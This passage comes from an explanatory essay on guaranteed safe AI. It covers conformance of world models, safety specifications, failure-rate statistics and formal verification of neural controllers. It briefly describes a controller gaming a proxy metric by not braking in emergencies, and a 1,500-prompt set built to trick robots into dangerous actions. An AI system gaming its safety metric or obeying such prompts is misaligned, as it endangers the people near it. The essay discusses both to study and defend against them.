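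The low share for sensors is partly a result of the method. Li and colleagues warn that their broad "system abstraction" tag, which accounts for 35.5% of the total, may have absorbed assumptions about sensors and neural networks. Their choice of papers also favoured modelling and verification, and some authors may have cut assumptions to save space. The survey is therefore better evidence of the assumptions stated in papers than of those that deployed systems rely on, although an engineer who wants to reuse a proof has to work from the stated assumptions.

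### Checking a model against measurements

Engineers often fit a model to measurements so that its average error is small. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, explain that this does not support a safety proof because the model describes typical behaviour but puts no limit on how far the real system can depart from it. Suppose five test stops gave decelerations of 5.6, 5.3, 5.8, 5.1 and 5.5 metres per second squared. A model using the average, 5.46, predicts a braking distance of 36.6 metres from 20 metres per second, but the weakest stop needed 39.2 metres.

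An older approach, proposed in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), is to run the model and the finished system from the same starting conditions with the same inputs, and search for the inputs on which their outputs differ most. A large difference exposes a bug. If the search finds none, the two may still differ by an unknown amount in untested cases.

More recent work uses reachset conformance. A model is reachset conformant if its reachable set contains everything the real system can do, at every moment and in every permitted test. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety properties carry over from the model to the system if and only if the model is reachset conformant. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real car, so researchers take measurements instead and look for the smallest amount of uncertainty that makes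 the model enclose all of them. For the five stops, this is the range from 5.1 to 5.8.

A sixth stop could still give 4.9. If it takes place in the same conditions as the others, each of the six is equally likely to be the weakest, so the chance that the sixth sets a new minimum is 1 in 6. After n stops, the chance is 1 in n + 1. The engineers would need 9,999 test stops to reduce it to 1 in 10,000. Statistical guarantees for conformant models use this kind of reasoning. They can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution, but they require new cases to come from the same distribution as the tests.

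Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities in such cases, because chance enters twice. The data may happen to be unrepresentative, and a later drive may happen to go badly. Their template is

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the collection of the data and Ω is the operation of the system. It means that at least a share 1 − δ of all possible data collections would lead to a system that keeps its guarantee with probability at least 1 − α.

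In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied conformance to a car's brake system on a test bench. One model covered all the operating conditions and hardware variants. They also modelled a hydraulic unit purely from its inputs and outputs, as a manufacturer would have to do with a supplier's sealed component. When the design changed, they immediately enlarged the model's uncertainty, then reduced it with new measurements, without rebuilding the model. They proved that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. With five parts in four versions each, an engineer would analyse 20 part models instead of 1,024 complete systems. This gives physical systems some of the reuse that a processor's semantics gives software, though each part model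 still relies on measurements that become outdated as the part wears.

How closely a model must match the real system depends on what the engineer wants to prove. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff compare three strengths of conformance, using a pendulum as an example. Suppose it hangs at rest and a single push moves it a distance a to the left or right. The next two position readings will then both be a or both be −a. A reachset-conformant model need only allow both values at each reading, so it can permit a jump from one side to the other. Such a model is enough to prove that the pendulum never goes beyond a, but not that it stays on one side. Proving that it stays on one side requires trace conformance, in which the model reproduces every real sequence of outputs. Simulation conformance also covers the internal state, such as the pendulum's speed, and requires measurements of it. The stronger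 forms let engineers prove more properties but generally make the model more conservative.

### Levels of world model, and learned ones

Writing equations by hand works for brakes, but is hopeless for a city street. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade world models by how much safety each would give if someone succeeded in building it:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data.
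- Level 1: the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- Level 2: a machine-learning system generates probabilistic models of cause and effect. People can test whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: human experts have fully audited the probabilistic models.
- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of fundamental physical laws.
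- Level 5: there is no world model, because the safety specification must hold in every possible world.

Level 5 is the strictest requirement, though it may look like a return to level 0. The proof about `must_brake` comes close to it, because the function returns the right answer for every permitted speed and distance, whatever the road is like, provided the computer works. That proof relates inputs to outputs. If the specification mentions an outcome, such as a collision, the verifier needs a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect systems to mix levels, with strict models for the machine's own parts and looser ones for people.

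Several groups in 2026 tried to make proofs possible for learned models, which start near level 1. No formula gives the image a camera will produce, so Akinwande and colleagues trained a small neural network to generate it. The inputs are the car's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting, each with a fixed range, so a verifier can consider every image the network can generate within those ranges. The network reproduced new colour images better than an earlier one with 130 times as many parameters, scoring 0.823 against 0.489 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match.

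Using this model of the camera, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells of the colour benchmark safe and found a crash in 3,498. The other 1,825 are undecided, nearly all because they had not yet been analysed. Not all the crashes are the controller's fault. The grid includes cars travelling at 30 metres per second only a few metres from the obstacle, and the benchmark's braking figures imply that no controller could prevent a crash in nearly a third of the grid. The model is cautious in one respect, since it lets the lighting change arbitrarily twenty times a second. But it was trained on simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera, so their proofs apply only to the model.

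*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) links its safety guarantee to data statistically. Its system learns from video to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to predict how that list changes when a robot acts. The system's prediction errors are measured on data kept out of training, and these set an error limit that a new prediction should exceed only with a small chosen probability. The robot then plans only movements that stay safe for every error within the limit. Keeping the total risk to 5% over 20 steps allows each step a risk of only 0.25%, and a finite limit then requires at least 399 measured errors.

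In simulation, the robot stayed within its constraints in all trials on two tasks and in 94% of trials on a third, where an arm had to keep a cube below 9 centimetres. Without the error margins, the same planner met the constraint in 31% of the cube trials. The theorem assumes that errors in operation are statistically interchangeable with the measured ones. A planner that chooses its own movements can break this assumption by steering into situations that the data hardly covered. Nath and colleagues reduce this risk by restricting plans to a region where they have data and by collecting that data from varied, randomised runs, but neither step proves that the assumption holds.

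Related methods account for safety analysis when training the model. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes training a model to favour accuracy in the quantities that matter for safety, then using statistical limits on its error to calculate reachable sets at a chosen confidence level. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) describes training the model so that a tool can compute tight bounds on its reachable sets.

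*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for models that track where they are reliable. Its example is a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot's model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data, which means someone would have to let the robot use the shortcut before it is certified.

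### Whether a proof can reach the physical world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that it can produce guarantees about real machines. Andrew Dickson, whose essay cites the Mars lander, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. The lander's proof did not address causes of failure outside the software. He also notes that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it cannot crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money and companies have invested heavily. He concludes that we can expect, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

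Dickson also thinks that the systems that matter most are too complex to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of a very simple cell, with two billion atoms, covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, he argues, a machine's owner could not easily tell whether it matched the one described in the proof, because its circuits might contain a defect or a hidden back door.

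In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model has only "moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who develops the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, values formal verification as one method among several, but he would rather researchers spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

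Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, answered Dickson with the example of bridges. Engineers have equations, tables of material properties and knowledge of where their models apply, and the bridges they build often last for generations. He proposes encoding the design rules in Lean so that anyone can check a proof that a design follows them. As evidence for the value of theory, Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with a later failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

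The bridge example refutes the claim that models of physical things are only ever rough and short-lived. It does not show that proving the rules were followed would add much safety, because confidence in bridges comes from experience and generous margins. Another participant in the debate objected that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still succeed. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. He worries most about attacks by capable AI, so the example does not prove his main case.

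Omohundro also appealed to fundamental physics. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that known theory covers everything in everyday experience, and Omohundro infers that complete formal rules already exist. This answers Dickson's complaint that physics lacks such rules, but it offers little practical help, because engineers measure a tyre's grip rather than derive it from quantum fields. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. Omohundro has a better reply to the demand for enormous simulations, which is that proofs often do not need them. For example, the energy of an ideal weight on a spring is constant, and this limits its swing for all time. Finding a comparable shortcut for a brain or a crowd is difficult.

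Some of the disagreement is about what the advocates are promising. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders point to narrower proposals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine compares each order with a fixed list, the proof would need hardly any biology, because it would be mostly about code and hardware. This makes the narrow claim defensible, but a dangerous sequence that is not on the list would still get through.

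The collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, after a container ship lost power and struck it, prompted a debate about how detailed a model should be. Omohundro asked whether better-verified ships and bridges could have prevented the collapse. A sceptic replied that a power source never fails on a circuit diagram, and that a ship is impossible to model at the level of basic physics. At most, one could prove a modelled power supply safe against a list of modelled threats. Omohundro accepted that physical failures will happen and said the aim is to bound their probability and limit the damage. This abandons the zero failure rate that Dickson attacked. Such a bound can only be as accurate as the failure data and the list of threats it relies on.

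Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is also the best answer to Hatfield-Dodds. Moving the problem from the controller to the model helps if the model is easier to check. For the brakes it is, because a test bench can measure the weakest deceleration, while no test can try a controller in every possible situation. Nobody has shown that the same is true for a city full of people.

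Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that AI systems able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is weak evidence that a safety proof is possible, because a model inside such a system could be good enough for planning but useless for verification if nobody could read it or compute bounds for it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that, where human behaviour is involved, a model may have to be either less accurate or less readable.

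## Stating what counts as safe, and how rare failure must be

A world model can predict how a car will move, but a safety specification is needed to define which movements are acceptable. The specification uses the same quantities as the model, which for the braking car are the distance d to the obstacle, the speed v and the time.

### From a forbidden region to a probability

The simplest safety specification names a region of states that the system must never enter. For the braking car, this is every state in which d is below zero. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, expresses the requirement as

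□ (d ≥ 0),

where the box means "at every moment from now on".

A car that never leaves the garage also meets this requirement. If engineers want the car to get somewhere, they can write a reach-avoid specification: reach the goal, and avoid the hazard on the way. Suppose the obstacle is a barrier and the car should stop within 10 metres of it:

(d ≥ 0) U (v = 0 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 10).

The U stands for "until". The condition on the left must hold until the one on the right comes true, and the one on the right must eventually come true. Before the goal was added, the proof only had to assume a lower limit on deceleration, because weak brakes are the worst case for hitting the barrier. Proving that the car also stops close to the barrier requires an upper limit, because strong brakes can stop it too early. At 8 metres per second squared, a car that follows the 52-metre rule stops at least 15 metres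 short, which violates the specification although nobody is in danger.

Temporal logic can also set deadlines. Let r be the sensor reading and a the deceleration, and let ◇[0, 0.5] mean "at some moment in the next half second". An engineer might write

□ (r < 52 and v > 0 → ◇[0, 0.5] (a ≥ 5)).

This looks like the braking rule, but a car that touches its brakes for an instant every half second satisfies it and hardly slows down. The engineer has to require that the braking, once begun, continues until the car stops:

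□ (r < 52 and v > 0 → ◇[0, 0.5] ((a ≥ 5) U (v = 0))).

None of these formulas allows for chance. A probabilistic specification does, for example by requiring

Pr[d ≥ 0 throughout one hour] ≥ 1 − ε.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of the UK programme, gives a general pattern: if condition A holds at one time, the probability that condition B holds at a later time lies within a stated range. This adds time and probability to the kind of precondition and postcondition used for `must_brake`. A verifier can prove such a limit by finding a function that bounds the risk from every state.

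A real car needs many rules, and they can conflict. For example, it may have to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", in which each rule takes whatever form suits it and the rules are ranked by priority. In scenarios the designers didn't plan for, a backup system would maintain a smaller set of core rules.

### Harm compared with what

Some crashes are unavoidable, including many in the braking benchmark, and a limit on all harm would count them against the controller. Dalrymple's thesis therefore proposes limiting the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), keeps this idea and gives as an example an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

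For the braking car, the result depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If the AI system controls only the brakes, doing nothing means driving on at constant speed. A controller that never brakes does the same, so by this measure it harms nobody, however many obstacles it hits. If the baseline is a parked car, the same controller counts as causing all of those collisions.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a harder case. An automated car on a highway detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds. It is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Had it done nothing, it would have hit the other car and injured both drivers much more severely. Bob insists that, if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. If he is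 right, the system helped him compared with doing nothing but harmed him compared with alerting him.

Beckers and colleagues score the outcomes for Bob as 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision. They define an action as harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default, rather than a better one. With "no injury" as the default, steering into the fence harms Bob. They call the harm strict only if the alternative action would not have left him worse off. If the car's only options were the fence and doing nothing, the harm is not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. If alerting Bob was an option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options to count.

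Like the UK programme, *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares an action with a default action. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent which takes the default action can then never cause harm. By that definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug does no harm, even if the patient has a rare, severe reaction. The same loophole applies to the controller that never brakes. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default outcome, and they accept that people will disagree about what it should be. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Anyone who writes a specification for a car has to settle such a disagreement before the proof can start.

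### No formula for a pedestrian

Software specifications usually describe outputs. For a small component they can be complete, and the one for `must_brake` nearly is. Dalrymple notes that a specification of inputs and outputs can express some useful properties of an AI system, such as resistance to small malicious changes in its input, but cannot express any kind of physical safety, which depends on what happens on the road.

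A pedestrian detector takes in an image and returns yes or no, as an ordinary program might, but nobody can write down the condition that the pixels must meet for a yes. The person may be 20 pixels high, half hidden by a van or in a costume, and a life-size photograph on a bus shelter must not count. A formula that sorted every image correctly would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. Engineers can collect images that people have labelled, but the labels specify the right answer only for those images.

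Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole vehicle instead. In the world model, a pedestrian is an object with a position, so "the moving car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian" is easy to write, regardless of which software processes the camera images. The hard part is then the model, which needs a bound on that software's errors. Another approach is to write the logic by hand and let a trained network decide what counts as a pedestrian. A proof would then show only that the car avoids whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian.

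Harm in general is even harder to define, because people disagree about edge cases. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. For example, if a manufacturer measures danger by the number of emergency stops, a controller trained to reduce that number could do so by not braking in emergencies.

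### Three billion hours

Aircraft regulators ask for faults that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Test driving cannot establish a failure rate that low.

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n failure-free hours, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

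λ ≤ 3/n.

After a thousand hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the system fails at most 3 times per thousand hours. To show with the same confidence that it fails at most once per billion hours, they need about three billion hours without a failure. One car would have to drive day and night for 340,000 years, and 10,000 cars for 34 years. If one failure occurs during testing, the total rises to 4.7 billion hours. If the software changes, the earlier hours may not be valid evidence for the new version.

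Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, and say one may conclude that it "probably" fails less than once in a million miles. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million without any. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them.

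Redundancy reduces the amount of testing needed if the components fail independently. Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors and crashes only if both fail in the same hour, which must happen no more than once in a billion hours. If the failures are independent, each detector can fail about once in 32,000 hours, and showing that takes about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. But fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner together, so their failures may not be independent. Testing the joint failure rate directly would again take three billion hours. A proof can avoid some of this testing by starting from events that are common enough to measure, as the earlier calculation did with weak and late braking.

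### What a 96% success rate measures

On 10 November 2026, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bins to trays in the order each vehicle needed, with 96% success (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026). Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% gap to be difficult to close (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*).

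A robot that fails once in 25 attempts and makes one attempt a minute fails 2.4 times an hour, or 2.4 billion times as often as the aircraft limit allows. But the two figures count different events, because the robot's figure counts failed tasks, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the robot freezes because a worker has walked up to it, it fails the task safely. If it fills the tray but its elbow hits the worker, the attempt still counts as a success, so even a 100% success rate would put no limit on injuries.

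DeepMind reported some safety results separately, including, according to Infobae, a 33% rise in safely completed tasks with obstacles nearby and a 43% rise with people nearby. These figures are improvements on an earlier system and do not show how often the robot endangers anyone. The company also released 1,500 prompts that try to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. Infobae reports that DeepMind's system resisted 99.5% of attempts, while UA.News reports 98.8%. Even if it had resisted all 1,500, the same arithmetic would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1 in 500, and only for prompts like those in the set. The models can also detect people entering the robot's work area and are designed to stop, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

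### Who chooses the limit

Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day cover 365 million hours a year. A limit of one fatal failure per 10 million hours allows about 37 such failures a year, and a limit of one per billion allows about one every three years. An average can also hide who bears the risk, since the cars could meet either limit even if most of their victims were people walking at night.

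Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set these limits, ideally by collective deliberation. They mention the societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, so a crash that kills a hundred people can have a stricter limit than one that kills one. In its first thesis, the UK programme planned to fund two to four social science teams to work out how the people affected could set risk thresholds. Ammann still lists this among the open challenges, including what to do when people's preferences are only partly known. Meanwhile, a manufacturer's design choice can set the limit without anyone noticing. In Bob's case, allowing 10 seconds for a driver to react removed the option of alerting him.

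### Turning intentions into formulas

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the harder part, so Ammann wants tools that help people write and audit it. The most developed work on this concerns software. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean automatically translating a user's informal intent into specifications a machine can check. These range from single test cases to complete descriptions from which a tool generates the code.

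The main obstacle is that only the user knows whether a specification is right. As a substitute for the user's judgment, Lahiri checks the specification against examples. It is sound if it accepts every correct output, and complete if it rejects outputs that someone has deliberately made wrong. In one case, the language model GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. Expert reviewers missed this gap and rated the specification "strong", but the automated check found it.

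Lahiri reports several other results:

- On a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed.
- A system called TiCoder finds inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.
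- A system called 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions, and from these into provably correct code for reading the data.

Most of this evidence comes from benchmark problems with small, self-contained functions, and the developer study was small. Lahiri lists side effects and programs that do several things at once as unsolved problems, and a car's software involves both.

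The same checks would be useful for physical specifications. An engineer could alter a recording of a proper emergency stop so that the brakes come on only for an instant every half second, then test whether the formula still accepts it. The first braking formula would accept it, which exposes the error. TiCoder's method would suggest asking the user whether a car that stops 15 metres short of the barrier has done what they wanted. The engineer or a tool has to come up with the faulty stop, and a world model has to predict where the car ends up.

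## Bounding what a neural controller can do

When the proof of `must_brake` failed, the programmer could find the faulty multiplication because each term of the function stood for something. A trained network has no such terms. It consists of layers of nodes, each of which multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A training program chooses the weights, and nobody specifies what each one represents.

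*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) says that manual reasoning about large networks is impossible because people cannot make sense of their structure. The seL4 team could prove its invariants because programmers had written the kernel to maintain them, but nobody can say what property a given node in a network ought to satisfy. Testing also leaves gaps. A slight change in the input can change a network's output unexpectedly, so a good result for one input is weak evidence about similar inputs.

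A typical controller network performs a fixed number of steps, and each step is a weighted sum or a ReLU, so a computer can follow a whole region of inputs through the network and calculate bounds on its outputs.

### Limits for a whole region

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose the safety specification requires y to be at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The ReLU of x₂ − x₁ has the same range. Adding the two ranges gives a y between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the specification.

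The limit of 2 is too high because both ReLUs would have to equal 1 at once, and they never do. If x₁ is larger than x₂, the second ReLU is zero. Interval arithmetic forgets this connection as soon as it has calculated the two ranges. Splitting the inputs into two cases restores it:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

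The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic can prove the limit of 1.5 only after the split.

Better methods pass forward more information than a pair of numbers. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so every limit remains a formula in the inputs. Let z = x₁ − x₂. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) is at most (1 − z)/2. These two lines sum to 1, so linear bounds give the true limit for this network without any split.

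They are not always so lucky. Let z again lie between −1 and 1, and take

t = ReLU(z) − 2 × ReLU(z − 0.5).

The output t is 0 until z reaches 0, climbs to 0.5 at z = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at z = 1. Suppose the specification requires t to be at most 0.6. The first ReLU is again at most (z + 1)/2. The second is subtracted, so the verifier needs a line below it, which can be α(z − 0.5) for any slope α between 0 and 1. The best choice, α = 1/4, gives an upper bound of 0.75 on t. This exceeds 0.6, so the verifier has to split at z = 0. Below zero, both ReLUs are 0 and so is t. Above zero, the first ReLU equals z, and the slope α = 1/2 gives an upper bound of z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5.

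The α in α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, refers to these slopes. The verifier adjusts them by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search similar to the one that trains networks, until the limits are as tight as it can make them. The β refers to a method for including the conditions from each split in the calculation.

### Branch and bound

The general procedure is called branch and bound:

1. Calculate limits on the output for the whole region. If they meet the specification, the region is finished.
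2. Otherwise, run the network on promising inputs from the region. If one violates the specification, stop. The property is false, and this input is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, cut an input range in two, or treat the positive and negative cases of one ReLU separately, and return to step 1 with each part.

With enough time, a verifier can settle any question about a small network by splitting on its ReLUs, because only linear algebra remains once the sign of every ReLU is fixed. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, most of these never arise, because many ReLUs keep the same sign throughout the region, and the verifier can use the linear bounds to settle large groups of cases together.

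Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly (here, by running the network on a proposed counterexample), and a fast method for solving one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The figure of 2³⁰⁰ is therefore the number of cases in an exhaustive search, and cleverer methods may need far fewer.

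A benchmark in the annual contest for neural network verifiers shows why verification is difficult. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark's designer turned logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means determining whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. One half of the network calculates whether the conditions hold, and the other half detects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that determines whether the network has the specified property therefore also solves the puzzle.

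### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes in five numbers describing an encounter, such as the speeds and courses of the two aircraft, and calculates a score for each of five advisories. One advisory, "clear of conflict", means the aircraft can hold its course, and the others tell it to turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

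Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to prove that the collision-avoidance networks always report "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never report it if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small disturbances do not change the advisory.

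Verifiers now compete on ten properties of these networks. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 queries. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

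Much of this success comes from splitting. A deliberately simple entrant called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splits, proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

Each refuted query comes with a specific encounter in which the network gives advice that the property forbids. The aircraft would not necessarily collide, since later advice might correct the mistake. Each of the 139 proofs also concerns only a single advisory, so an aircraft could receive a series of individually permitted advisories and still end up too close to another aircraft.

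### From one decision to a whole manoeuvre

To prove that a manoeuvre is safe, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, in which the controller acts on the plant and the plant's new state becomes the controller's next input. Starting from the set of possible initial states, the verifier bounds the network's output over that set, then uses the world model to bound where those outputs could take the plant. The result is the reachable set at the next moment, and the verifier repeats the process from there. If no reachable set touches the forbidden region, the manoeuvre is safe within the model.

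The main difficulty is that errors accumulate. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, with x between −1 and 1. Once a second, a network calculates the correction u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, and the car's position becomes x + 0.5u. The car halves its distance from the centre every second and is within a millimetre of it after ten seconds.

Interval arithmetic puts u between −1 and 1, so the next position is between −1.5 and 1.5. This range allows for a car that is a metre to the right and steers further right, which the network would never do. The range grows by a factor of 1.5 every round, so after ten rounds the calculation allows the car to be 58 metres from the centre, and the proof fails even though the controller is perfect.

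Linear bounds preserve the link between position and correction. They give u ≤ (1 − x)/2 − x, so the next position is at most x/4 + 1/4. This bound is largest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5, the true value. Verification tools use more elaborate versions of the same idea. The tool CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state with an added margin for error.

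With realistic networks and plants, some excess remains in every round. If each round makes the set 10% wider than it should be, 50 rounds make it 117 times too wide. An excess of 1% has a similar effect over 500 rounds. A wider set also increases the excess in later rounds, because more ReLUs can have either sign, which loosens the limits on the network. A controller that pulls the plant firmly towards one state counteracts this growth, as in the lane-keeping example.

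Engineers can also divide the starting states into small pieces and analyse each one separately, as Akinwande and colleagues did for the braking benchmark. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of uncertain quantities, since cutting each of six ranges into ten pieces produces a million cases.

### What the closed loop adds for aircraft

VerticalCAS is a closed-loop benchmark based on the same family of collision-avoidance systems. Its controller advises pilots to climb or descend, using nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 nodes. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards the intruder's altitude. The two aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The specification requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds.

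The world model has to include the pilot, who may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. Sasaki and colleagues report results for a pilot who always picks the middle one and for a pilot who always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, analysed both pilots and agreed on every case:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
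|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | refuted |
| 25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 | refuted | refuted |

Each analysis took less than half a second. At 22.5 feet per second the outcome depends on the pilot, which no analysis of the networks alone could have shown. The refutations at the two highest speeds reveal little about the networks, because no advice could have met the specification at those speeds. According to the benchmark's equations, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and immediately accelerates upwards as hard as the model allows (a third of gravity) is still less than 100 feet above it after two seconds.

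None of the refuted cases is a near mid-air collision, which the benchmark defines as a gap of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally. The specification checks only the vertical gap, and ten seconds into the encounter the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation.

### Closed-loop results in 2025 and 2026

VerticalCAS is one of 12 benchmarks in the neural control category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify hybrid systems. Four tools took part in 2026, all on the same computer. Their times for some of the other benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

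| Task | Hidden layers of the controller | Time covered | Proved by | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 layers of 20 nodes | 5 s | all four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 s | – |
| Bring a quadcopter to a set height and hold it there | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min | JuliaReach |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach in 2.2 min, CORA in 6.9 min | JuliaReach |
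| The same, with a network trained to be easier to verify | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | all four tools, in 2 to 33 s | – |
| Limit a spacecraft's speed as it docks | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | none | CORA, JuliaReach |

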